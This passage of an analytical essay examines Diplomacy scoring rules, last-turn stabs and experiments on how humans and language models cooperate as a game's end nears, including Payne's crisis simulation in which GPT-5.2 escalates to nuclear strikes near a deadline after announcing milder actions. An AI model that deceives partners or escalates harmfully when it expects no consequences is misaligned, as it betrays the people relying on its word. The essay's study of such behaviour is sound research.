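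Some players want to reward second place. Calhamer objected that this would give the leader something to offer its opponents. The leader can promise second place without giving up the win, as it would have to do for a draw. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*, an essay by a Finnish tournament judge, makes the same argument and notes that the leader will keep such a promise. The deal ruins the alliance that would have stopped the leader, even though both players keep their word.

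### Counting centres

Tournament organisers need to rank players whose games mostly end without a winner, and draw-size scoring leaves many of them tied. Sum-of-squares scoring separates them by centre count. Each player's share is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all the players' squares. *Tournament Scoring* (2020) works through a game that ended 12-9-8-5. The squares add up to 314, so the player with 12 centres gets 144/314, or 45.9%. Taking one more centre from the player with nine would have raised that share to 52.5%.

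The table shows how much a stab on the last turn would be worth to the attacker under each rule.

| Position and stab | Solo-only | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 11-11-7-5: a leader takes two centres from the other leader | 0% → 0% | 25% → 25% | 38.3% → 52.2% |
| 16-8-6-4: the leader takes two centres from the second player | 0% → 100% | 25% → 100% | 68.8% → 100% |
| 12-11-10-1: the leader takes the smallest player's last centre | 0% → 0% | 25% → 33.3% | 39.3% → 43.3% |

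Under draw-size scoring, a last-turn stab improves the attacker's score only if it wins the game or eliminates somebody. Under sum-of-squares scoring, every centre counts, and it matters who loses it. In an 11-11-7-5 position, a leader who takes two centres from the other leader scores 52.2%, compared with 49.7% for taking them from the player with seven and 48.6% for taking them from the player with five. The attacker has 13 centres in each case, but taking them from the other leader leaves the lowest sum of squares, at 324 compared with 340 and 348. Two allies who have grown into joint leaders therefore each gain most by attacking the other.

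Under sum-of-squares scoring, the player with 16 centres already has 68.8% of the points, so a solo adds only 31.2 percentage points, compared with 75 under draw-size scoring. If this player can either accept the current result or make an attack that would end in a solo or nothing, the attack is worth making only if its chance of success is above 68.8%. Under draw-size scoring, the chance only has to be above 25%. Sum-of-squares scoring makes small betrayals more attractive and discourages gambles on a win.

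Supporters of sum-of-squares scoring like the definite results and the livelier games. Critics on the webDiplomacy forum reply that it leaves badly weakened players with too little to play for. When four powers hold 16, 8, 6 and 4 centres, the smallest gets 4.3% of the points, compared with 25% in an equal draw. One critic argued that a power with three centres is better off giving up and starting another game, and called quitting the worst problem in online Diplomacy.

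Calhamer believed in equal shares for agreed draws, but he also proposed a rule for unfinished games, which Agar adapted for a British tournament in *The National Diplomacy Championship Finals 1995*. The rule divides each player's centres by the number still needed to win, then shares out the points in proportion to the results. A player with 12 centres needs six more and scores 2, while a player with 16 needs two more and scores 8. In the 11-11-7-5 position, taking two centres from the other leader would raise the attacker's share from 37.7% to 56.3%, a larger gain than under sum-of-squares scoring.

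Other tournaments reward finishing order. Hood describes the Carnage system, in which a player who finishes first with 12 centres gets 7,012 points and a player who finishes second with 11 gets 6,011. Capturing one centre is worth about a thousand points if it swaps the two players, but only one point if it leaves the order unchanged.

### Players who follow the points

Players adjust their promises to the scoring rule. At the 2019 DipCon, the North American championship, the organisers randomly chose a scoring system from past tournaments before each round. Steve Cooley, who won, described his games in the same issue of *Diplomacy World*.

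In the sum-of-squares round, Cooley wrote, the goal was to get well ahead while keeping as many other players as possible alive. He and his partner Chris Brand finished with 14 centres each, and four other players split the last six 2-2-1-1. Cooley and Brand each had 48.8% of the points. If one opponent had held all six centres, they would have had 45.8% each. Under draw-size scoring, the same six-way result would have given them only 16.7% each, and the four small powers would have been worth eliminating.

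The scoring system in the last round rewarded quick, small draws. Cooley, playing Germany, and Edi Birsan, playing England, proposed a two-way draw after 1906, when Cooley had 16 centres and Birsan 11. Cooley didn't stab Birsan. He thought he could probably have won outright, but doing so would have earned him only half a tournament point more.

One champion's account of his own games can't show how most players behave, and Cooley also enjoyed playing with Birsan, which may have influenced his decision. Still, he was two centres from a solo with an ally beside him, and he said he kept the alliance because of the scoring.

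### The final fall turn

Tournaments set end dates because full games take too long. According to *Variable Length Tournament Diplomacy*, a game can last 20 game years or more, and each year takes about 40 minutes to play face to face. A tournament round usually lasts six or seven hours, enough for about ten game years at most. Agar lists 1908, 1910 and 1911 as typical end dates.

A known end date creates a fall turn to which nobody can reply. Suppose two allies, A and B, have 11 centres each on that turn, and the other players have seven and five. If they keep their agreement, A takes a centre from the player with seven and B takes one from the player with five. Either could instead take two centres from the other. Under sum-of-squares scoring, A's share would be:

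| | B keeps the agreement | B stabs |
|---|---:|---:|
| A keeps the agreement | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| A stabs | 50.6% | 38.3% |

A gets a larger share by stabbing, whether or not B stabs. The same is true for B, so they stab each other and both finish with less than if they had kept the agreement. Under draw-size scoring, every entry in the table would be 25%, because all four players survive and nobody reaches 18 centres. An end date removes the punishment for a stab, but the scoring rule makes this stab worthwhile. Sum-of-squares scoring with a fixed last year provides both conditions, and Brown and colleagues also used it to test their agent.

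The victim has some protection because a unit can move only one province per turn unless a fleet carries it. An ally who plans to take a centre in the last fall usually needs a unit next to it by the end of spring. The victim can look for such units and order its own to defend, but the defending units can't then attack anyone else.

Players and organisers report many last-turn stabs. In *Variable Length Tournament Diplomacy*, David Norman calls them common and says that players try to improve their position as time runs out instead of playing as they would in a full game. Townsend, in *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments*, reports seeing a player grab five or six centres on the last move by colluding with another, and proposes capping each player's count at 18. The judge at Arkenstone Publishing describes a "last year mad centre grab" and is tempted to call tournament Diplomacy a separate variant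 of the game. None of them counted the stabs, and people remember a dramatic last turn better than a quiet one, so we can't tell from their accounts how often allies stayed loyal to the end.

Defenders of last-turn stabs argue that everybody knows when the game will end, so a player who leaves a border open on the last turn has made a mistake. They add that, as in a race, whoever is ahead at the finish wins. The Arkenstone essay replies that in a full game a player has to weigh captured centres against the enemies made by taking them. Stopping play at a fixed date rewards the captures before those enemies have had time to retaliate.

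In the same essay, the judge suggests adding a peace conference at the end, in which groups of players could vote to deduct points from their enemies. Victims could then punish a stab made on the final turn. The judge concedes that this may be too complicated to be worthwhile in an ordinary Diplomacy tournament.

Norman's article also describes games of variable length. If players don't know which year will be the last, a stab in any fall may be followed by another year of war. In the example above, A gains 8.2 percentage points by stabbing a loyal partner if the game ends at once. Suppose that, if the game continues, the war leaves A 16.4 points worse off than keeping the alliance. The stab is then worthwhile only if the chance of another year is below one-third. This uncertainty can protect alliances in the middle years of a game, although the hall's closing time still sets a last possible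 year.

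## Experiments that change when the game ends: people and language models

Variable-length tournaments rely on players keeping alliances longer when they can't tell which year will be the last. Tournament results alone can't show whether players do this, because games with different end dates also differ in their players, scoring and board positions. In a laboratory, an experimenter can hold the payoffs fixed and change only the rule that ends the game.

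### A die or a fixed number of rounds

The economist Pedro Dal Bó made this comparison in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). People played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, under one of two kinds of rule. In the "dice" games, another round followed with a stated probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the "finite" games, the players knew they would play exactly one, two or four rounds. The dice games have expected lengths of one, two and four rounds, matching the finite games, so expected length can't explain a difference in cooperation between matched games.

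Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's experiment with language models, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* reports their results beside his. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| Expected number of rounds | Dice game | Finite game |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 21.4% |

With one expected round, the two rules differ only in wording, and people cooperated equally rarely under both. With two expected rounds, they cooperated nearly three times as often when a die decided the end. With four, the cooperation rate was still 16 percentage points higher with the die.

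The payoffs in the copied version are 65 points each for mutual cooperation and 35 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets 10. Lasting cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54. People cooperated most when that chance was 0.75, but even then they defected in more than 60% of their choices. That is compatible with the theory, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium however likely another round is.

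The finite games fit the theory less well. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of them, yet people cooperated twice as often over four rounds as over two. They may have hoped to build some trust first, as in the model by Kreps and colleagues, or they may not have reasoned back from the last round. The averages cover all rounds, so they don't show whether cooperation collapsed at the end.

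In the procedure that Zheng and colleagues copied, each session has a Red group and a Blue group, and no Red player meets the same Blue player twice, so the only future that matters to a player is the rest of the current match. Some sessions use the three continuation probabilities or game lengths in rising order and others in falling order, so that practice doesn't distort the comparison between conditions.

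Cooperation rates vary widely between experiments, so the differences within the table are more informative than any single figure. Affonso, who compared language models with earlier findings on people, cites a 2018 meta-study by Mengel in which people cooperated in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, roughly four times the rate in Dal Bó's one-round games.

### How many people cooperate in the last round

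Affonso also reports that when people know how long a game will last, cooperation declines over the game and usually settles between 10% and 20% in the last round, when nobody can punish defection. One source for this range is *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2018 study by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel.

That minority matters in the model by Kreps and colleagues, where doubt about the partner sustains cooperation. If, as a rough guess, the people who still cooperate in the last round are the committed ones, the chance of meeting one is between 10% and 20%. That is less than half of the roughly 43% at which the model would guarantee cooperation from the first turn of a Diplomacy game that stops after 1908. Real allies can still cooperate without that guarantee.

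### Language models in Dal Bó's experiment

Zheng and colleagues ran the dice and finite games with six language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. A session had 24 players, four copies of each model. In the prompt, the researchers told each player that it was a UCLA undergraduate recruited for a research project, gave the rules, and asked for a choice with a reason.

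| Condition | People | All six models | The four models without Claude |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dice, continuation probability 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% | 9.4% |
| Dice, 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% | 20.4% |
| Dice, 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% | 13.8% |
| Finite, one round | 10.3% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| Finite, two rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| Finite, four rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% | 18.2% |

The last column is a simple average of the rates for GPT-4o, o1, V3 and R1.

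Taken together, the six models cooperated more in the dice games than in the finite ones, as people did. But they cooperated almost as often when the chance of another round was 0 as when it was 0.75. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the presence of a future but not to increases in its likelihood. That conclusion is too generous to the models, because a game with a continuation probability of 0 has no future.

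The two Claude models account for most of the effect. Claude 3.5 cooperated in all of its choices when the prompt gave the chance of another round as 0, but in 37.5% when the prompt said there would be one round, although both prompts describe the same game. Claude 3.7 cooperated in 62.5% and 25% of its choices, respectively. The most likely explanation, which Zheng and colleagues also suggest, is that mentioning future rounds prompted cooperation even when the stated probability ruled them out.

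With Claude excluded, the models look more like people at 0, but their cooperation rises at 0.5 and falls again at 0.75. The reasoning models o1 and R1 hardly cooperated under any rule. Zheng and colleagues praise them for matching the theory in the one-round game, where defection is the best choice. At 0.75, however, constant defection is only one of several equilibria, and a poor one. Two copies of R1 that defect against each other each earn 35 points a round, when they could have earned 65 by cooperating.

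These percentages come from small samples. Each of a model's four copies met up to four opponents in two orders of play, so a model made at most 32 choices in the one-round game, and a gap of 9 percentage points is three choices. The models also played against one another, so a cooperative model that met o1 or R1 had good reason to stop cooperating, whatever the rule for ending the game.

### Raising the chance that a match stops

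Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, also varied the continuation probability. They entered language models in tournaments against ten fixed strategies, including tit for tat and the Grim Strategy. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. The prompt gave this probability, the payoffs and the history of the match.

The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the threshold is 0.5. The paper's percentages are chances of stopping, so the continuation probabilities are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Only the last is below the threshold. The next table shows a player's expected score against a partner who follows the Grim Strategy.

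| Chance of stopping | Average rounds | Score from always cooperating | Score from always defecting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 | 5.3 |

A player who understood the incentives could therefore keep cooperating with a cooperative partner when the chance of stopping rose from 10% to 25%, but would do better to defect at 75%.

All three settings used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The two models moved in opposite directions.

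| | Gemini, 10% | Gemini, 25% | Gemini, 75% | GPT-4o mini, 10% | GPT-4o mini, 25% | GPT-4o mini, 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cooperated, all rounds | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |
| Cooperated after being exploited | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0% | 15.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% |
| Cooperated after exploiting the other player | 20.2% | 12.8% | 0% | 33.3% | 55.9% | none occurred |

Gemini followed the theory closely. It cooperated in most rounds when the ending probability was 25% and almost stopped at 75%. Its behavior changed only modestly before that collapse. Gemini was already unforgiving, returning to cooperation after being exploited only 3.4% of the time, and this fell to 1.7%. At 75%, its few cooperative choices all came in the first round.

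GPT-4o mini became more forgiving between 10% and 25%, both after being exploited and after exploiting the other player. It cooperated most when another round was least likely. Even then it retaliated against exploitation five times, though the match ended each time before the other player could respond, so Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of this as unconditional cooperation isn't quite right.

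This was a disadvantage under the tournament rules. Each tournament had five phases, and after each one the strategies that scored above average gained copies, replacing some of the rest. In the 75% tournament, both copies of GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, and by the fifth 16 of the 24 players were Gemini. The other eight played a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection. Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move and GPT-4o mini 2.17, but the rule for copying squared each strategy's relative score, so a small shortfall was enough to eliminate GPT-4o mini.

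The models had to explain each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models code a tenth of the explanations. Where the two coders agreed, 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations in the 75% tournament mentioned how long the match might last. In the 25% tournament, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the moves whose explanations mentioned this and 81.6% of the others. In the 10% tournament, the two rates were nearly the same. This pattern is consistent with the prospect of an early end changing Gemini's choices, though an explanation written alongside a move isn't proof of what produced it.

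GPT-4o mini sometimes mentioned the end of the match but drew the opposite conclusion. In one explanation, it noted the 75% chance that the match would stop, then chose to cooperate because this might build trust if play went on, an argument that suits a long game.

These results come from one tournament per setting, so we don't know how much they would vary between runs. The population also changed during each tournament. By the last phases of the 75% tournament, most of Gemini's opponents were other copies of Gemini that also defected. In addition, every match ended after at most 30 rounds. A player who knew this could reason back from the limit, as Rasmusen's friends who agree to stop before midnight can. But the prompts gave the chance of stopping and apparently not the limit, which matches rarely reached.

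In a second study from 2025, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani planned games with a known length of 50 rounds and games with a 5% chance of stopping after each round, with the same payoffs. The 5% rule gives a continuation probability of 0.95, far above the threshold, and an average length of 20 rounds, so the two kinds of game differ in length as well as in certainty. The results don't separate the two kinds, so the study offers no evidence about the horizon.

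Other figures in it are hard to accept. The ten participants reportedly cooperated 78.5% of the time against fixed strategies and scored 4.12. If that score is an average per round over the same rounds, it is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.43 points, even against a partner who always cooperates.

### Ten announced rounds

Affonso tested a wider range of models, 25 from seven developers, and the prompt stated how long each game would last. Each game always had the same number of rounds, so the experiment can't show how a longer or shorter horizon changes behaviour, but it can show what happens in the last round, which can't be seen in the averages from the dice and finite games. For three of the ten rounds, the table gives the share of models' choices that were cooperative.

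| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 show the endgame effect most clearly. They cooperated about half the time in round nine and almost never in round ten. People also mostly defected in the final round, but every group in these figures still cooperated 10% to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano shows no endgame effect because it was not cooperating before the final round either.

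Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of their last-round choices. Affonso suggests that they treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, and notes that their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit to the end. He concedes that they may not have reasoned backward from the end. Their cooperation fell from 100% in round one, but this doesn't settle the question, because many of their opponents were programs that defect. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after an opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after an opponent had defected. A model that followed this pattern in the last round, without considering that the game was ending, would still cooperate with programs that had just cooperated.

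Affonso compares the Gemini pattern with the model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation and then exploits it. The pattern does have the right shape, but the same figures would result from a much simpler rule of copying the other player until the last round and then defecting. The two explanations differ over what a player should do in the rounds just before the end, when the other player may be about to defect too. Nine of the 25 models, including all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only against fixed programs. A program such as tit for tat doesn't change its play as the last round approaches, so a model facing it has no reason to defect early.

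The last-round figures also pool ten different games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Others include public-goods games and a game about whether to go to a crowded bar, where neither choice is always better, so a final-round rate above zero is not always a mistake. Each of the nine models played each program once per game, which gives Opus 4.6 only 72 trials.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear in both experiments, so they can be roughly compared. Where matches had a 10% or 25% chance of stopping, GPT-4o mini cooperated in about 87% of its choices and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85% and 77%. In Affonso's games of announced length, they cooperated in 50.3% and 28.5%. A known end would produce this kind of drop, but the opponents, payoffs and prompts also differed, and any of these could explain some of the gap. To isolate the effect, an experiment would need to keep the opponents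 and payoffs the same for both models and change only the sentence about when the game ends.

### Differences between model generations

Models from the same developer can differ from each other as much as people and machines do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32.2% of its last-round choices and Sonnet 4.6 in 58.9%. Averaged over all rounds, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Not every new release follows these trends. GPT-5.4, a larger model, cooperated in 48.4% of its choices, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.7%, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

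Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each company trains its models. This is hard to establish because most of the larger models faced only fixed programs, while the smaller ones also faced each other. Still, the results vary too widely to conclude that language models in general cooperate less near the end, since Gemini 3 Pro does but Claude Opus 4.6 does not.

All the models in these experiments now have successors. Payne and Alloui-Cros also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, which were small models even at the time of the tournaments. GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 and R1 are several generations old. Even the newest in Affonso's set, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer their developers' latest. Because neighbouring versions differed this much, the results for these releases give little basis for predicting how a current model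 would treat a last round.

### A deadline in a game with one winner

In all these games both players can do well, and a player who cooperates to the end loses at most a few points to a defector. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied a harsher setting. Two models led rival nuclear powers through a crisis, and one of them won. Each turn, both announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, with conventional attacks in between. Payne scored them on a scale that the models did not see, with 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

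GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, including one game for each model against a copy of itself. Twelve games had a stated deadline and nine did not. Their records against other models were as follows.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

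GPT-5.2 changed most. Without a deadline, it usually stopped at nuclear alerts and posturing, and its typical peak was 175 on Payne's scale. With a deadline, its typical peak was 900, which means threatening a strategic strike, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Easier opponents don't explain the gap, since its record against Claude Sonnet 4 alone went from 0–3 to 3–0.

The timing resembles a last-turn stab. Half of the deadline games ended at or within two turns of the deadline. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. In another, against Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, sometimes after announcing much harsher action. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it launched a large nuclear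 campaign.

Payne says that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint to strike when its opponent least expected it. His record of the game supports only part of this. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear campaign at 725 and chose that action. A rule that sometimes replaces a chosen action with a harsher one then raised it to 1,000. The choice was a surprise because GPT-5.2 had done less than it announced on earlier turns. It is a guess that GPT-5.2 built up this habit in order to break it.

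Payne acknowledges another weakness in a footnote. The games with deadlines also had different crisis stories from the games without them, so the stories may explain differences in how the models played. He argues that each model's style was consistent enough across scenarios to make this unlikely. But the claim about GPT-5.2 rests on four games without a deadline and eight with one, and the opponents were unbalanced, with Gemini 3 Flash as the opponent in one of the four and five of the eight.

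Even if the deadline was the cause, it worked differently from an end date in an alliance. The two powers were enemies from the first turn, and with only one winner they had nothing to promise each other. The player who was behind could have waited for a better chance in a game with no deadline. Here waiting meant certain defeat, so that player had little to lose by gambling. Its position resembles that of a small power in Diplomacy that is about to lose its last centre and can hand the game to the leader without making its own result worse, rather than that of an ally with an open border in front of it.

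### What seven players add

Players in the prisoner's dilemma experiments were not asked to make promises. They chose after seeing the payoffs and the past moves, so a player who defected in round ten broke no agreement. People who have given their word to a friend may be slower to defect than strangers who have said nothing, or they may use the promise to gain more by defecting. We can't tell which from the rate of cooperation between silent players.

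Retaliation in these games also comes only from the victim and takes a fixed form. A player who defects against tit for tat knows that the punishment is one round of defection. In Diplomacy, five other players see the orders. They may join the victim, demand a share of the gains in return for staying out, or decide that the attacker is now the main threat. They might punish a stab long after the victim has lost its units. They might also reward the stab, which the laboratory payoffs never allow.

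The experiments vary the length of the game but leave out the changing positions on a Diplomacy board. The temptation to defect is the same in every round, so any change in behaviour must come from the expected length of the game, from what has already happened or from chance. This makes the evidence on the shadow of the future cleaner than any Diplomacy game can provide, but it also excludes cases in which a stab in 1903 succeeds because the victim can't hit back. A four-round laboratory game is also short compared with the alliances that Diplomacy players care about, which last for several game years and in which the partners rarely know the chance that another season will follow.

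Finally, partners in a prisoner's dilemma never have to fight over what they have won. They can keep earning three points each by cooperating for as long as the game lasts, whereas two allies in Diplomacy eventually run out of other players' centres to take.

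## What records of human games show

Unlike the players in the laboratory games, people who play Diplomacy online make promises to each other, often over weeks or months of negotiation. The sites store their messages and orders, so a researcher can compare what two allies told each other with what they did next. But no experimenter sets the length of these games or holds other conditions constant, so the records are more useful for describing betrayals than for explaining why they happen when they do.

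### Finding friends and betrayers in the orders

Niculae and colleagues collected 249 games, containing 145,000 messages between players, from two online platforms. They identified alliances from the players' orders alone. They counted supporting another player's unit as a friendly act, and invading another player's territory or supporting that player's enemy as a hostile one.

In the main analysis, two players had a stable friendship if they had supported each other in at least two consecutive friendly acts over at least three seasons, with no more than five seasons between one act and the next. The friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, and the player who committed the first was the betrayer.

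These rules miss some stabs. Allies who leave a shared border empty but never support each other don't count as friends, so an attack across that border doesn't count as a betrayal. A stab in the opening comes too early to qualify. A stab on the last turn may not qualify either, because the game ends before the attacker can commit a second hostile act, unless both come in the same season. The method is therefore least reliable for last-turn stabs, which matter most in studying the endgame.

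The rules can also count an open change of sides as a betrayal. Niculae and colleagues reason that the victim can't have known what was coming, since nobody would support a player who was about to attack. This argument is convincing for the season of the last friendly act, but if the attack came a few seasons later, the attacker may have announced the end of the alliance in the meantime.

### Why older alliances break less often

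Niculae and colleagues report that a friendship of two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten or more seasons. Friendships were about five times as likely to turn into enmity as the reverse.

The age of a friendship is a poor guide to how near the game is to its end, so the fall from 35% to 23% is weak evidence against an endgame effect, even though alliances seem to become safer with time and the theory predicts the opposite. Two players who begin helping each other in spring 1901 complete ten seasons in fall 1905. Burton, in *The Statistician*, found a median length of 11 game years in games where players could negotiate freely, so this pair would typically have six years left. Two old enemies who join forces in 1910 to stop a leader have a very young friendship in a game that is nearly over.

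Fragile friendships also tend to end early, which makes the remaining ones look more loyal. As an invented example, suppose that 100 friendships begin together. Fifty are fragile, with a 30% chance of breaking each season, and fifty are sturdy, with a 5% chance.

| Seasons completed | Fragile alliances left | Sturdy alliances left | Share of remaining alliances that break next season |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
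| 0 | 50 | 50 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 12 | 41 | 10.7% |
| 8 | 3 | 33 | 7.0% |

Suppose the share of alliances that break each season falls from 17.5% in the first season to 7% in the ninth, only because the less reliable alliances have already broken. If the ninth season is the last, and this doubles every alliance's chance of breaking, the share rises to 14%. That is a large endgame effect, but the share is still lower than in the first season. A researcher who sorted alliances only by age would conclude that older alliances are more loyal.

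Some alliances also last until the game ends. If two allies agree to a draw in 1910, nobody can tell whether one would have betrayed the other in 1911. Niculae and colleagues don't say what period their percentages cover. If 23% is the chance that an old friendship would break at any later point, it is low partly because old friendships have fewer seasons left in which to break.

The study's main comparison can't show whether betrayals tend to come late in the game, because the researchers deliberately removed differences in timing. To test whether the language of friendships that end in betrayal differs from that of lasting ones, they paired each betrayal with a friendship that never ended in betrayal and was as similar as possible in length and in the number of seasons since the start of the game. After matching, the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. This is good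 design for a study of language, but it keeps the betrayals from coming noticeably later than the lasting friendships.

### What betrayers write

The differences in language are small. The eventual betrayer writes more positive sentences than players in the matched lasting friendships. The victim uses more words that refer to future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter", than the betrayer does. Niculae and colleagues suggest that the betrayer plans less because they are likely to know that the cooperation has no future, which would be an effect of the shadow of the future. Another explanation they offer is that a partner who keeps making plans and requests strains the alliance and so helps to end it.

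A statistical model that used these signs distinguished betrayals from lasting friendships 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. A second model tried to identify the season just before the last friendly act in friendships that lasted at least four seasons. It also did slightly better than chance, and 39% of its false alarms fell within two seasons of the last friendly act. As the break approached, betrayers grew more positive but less polite, and victims grew more polite.

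### Lies that the players marked themselves

Orders and messages don't show whether a player meant a promise when making it, so Peskov, Cheng and colleagues asked the players for *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020). They recruited people ranging from beginners to top-ranked players for twelve online games. Players sent all their messages through a chat program, which delivered each one only after the sender had marked it as truthful or a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. Players received at least $40 for finishing a game. Winning earned a $24 bonus, which the survivors of a draw could share, and telling the most lies that others believed earned $10.

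The players marked fewer than 5% of the 17,289 messages as lies. In the two games set aside for testing, recipients identified 42 of 207 lies, or about a fifth. The lies they tended to miss included promises of a long-term alliance.

These lies are not the same as stabs. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a later study of the same twelve games, sorted the lies by type and found that deceptive moves, the type closest to a broken promise about orders, made up less than 1.7% of all messages. That is at most about 290 messages, or roughly 24 a game, too few to compare one year with another reliably. A stab can also follow a message the sender marked as truthful, as when a player honestly promises in spring to leave an ally's border alone and changes their mind before fall.

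Peskov and colleagues chart lies by year for only one game. In 1906 Italy, the game's most skilful liar, persuaded England to attack its long-time ally Germany, then attacked England. In 1907 the other four survivors united because Italy had become too strong. Italy privately told each of them that it would accept a five-way draw, and they believed it. They expected the game to end that year and were unprepared when Italy attacked and eliminated Austria. Lies peaked in 1907, but the players did not agree to share the result until 1910.

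The peak came in the year when most of the players expected to stop. But Italy did not become careless about its promises in general as the end approached. Its lie was the offer to end the game, which worked because the other players wanted to believe it.

In its message to the other four, Italy also complained that they had earlier talked it into stabbing its ally after a "pretty excellent 7-year run" by offering to help it win, and had then turned on it. Italy wrote this in the middle of a deception, so it may have exaggerated. Still, if the account is roughly right, an alliance from the first year of the game broke when one partner thought a solo win was within reach.

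In another game, a player apologised to an ally for an earlier stab and proposed working together against France, since everyone would share in a draw when the game reached its "hard cap" in 1910. The player marked the message as a lie, and the ally believed it. So some of these players knew in advance which year their game would end, and at least one used that to gain an ally's trust.

The dataset is less clear about whether players lie more when they are ahead. Peskov and colleagues gave some of their lie-detecting programs the difference between the sender's and the recipient's supply-centre counts. With this information, a neural network that also read the earlier messages scored 26.1 on a 100-point scale, up from 19.7, while the human recipients scored 22.5. The information did not help a simpler program based on word lists. The researchers thought that a stronger player might feel free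 to lie to a weaker one, but the network's better score doesn't show whether stronger or weaker players lied more.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied a larger set of human games from the site webDiplomacy. They used a language model to label each message by tactic, such as reasoning, compliments or apologies, and compared the labels with each player's gain in centres that year. All eight tactics correlated with larger gains. The correlation for apologies was 0.18, which Li and colleagues attribute to politeness making cooperation easier. Gains may also lead to apologies, since a player who has just taken an ally's centre has a reason to apologise.

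Li and colleagues also plot the use of tactics against a player's centre count, which they treat as a rough measure of how far the game has progressed. The count is a poor measure for studying betrayal, because a player with three centres may be starting the game or close to elimination.

### How often games are drawn

Solo wins are nearly as common as draws in online games, although Niculae and colleagues call them rare and tournament players describe them the same way.

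Burton counted solos in 10,953 games of several kinds. Nelson, in *The Endgame in Diplomacy*, examined 260 games played over the internet, including 14 wins that the other players conceded early. A user of the webDiplomacy forum searched that site's records of games with negotiation in December 2020 and posted the totals in *How often do games draw?*

| Games | Number | Ended in a solo |
|---|---:|---:|
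| Burton, free negotiation | 5,492 | 46.7% |
| Burton, no negotiation | 4,878 | 58.8% |
| Nelson | 260 | 40.4% |
| webDiplomacy, draw-size scoring | 12,725 | 42.2% |
| webDiplomacy, draw-size scoring, large stakes | 281 | 20.3% |
| webDiplomacy, points for each centre | 27,084 | 63.5% |

The last row covers a discontinued rule that gave players points for their centres even when somebody else won, so a player in a strong second place had little reason to stop the leader. The forum user added the large-stakes games, in which players bet more than 100 of the site's points, as a rough way of picking out better players, and warned that there were few such games. The low figure does agree with *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), a paper on a game-playing program, which explains that experienced players often draw because they coordinate to keep anyone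 from reaching 18 centres.

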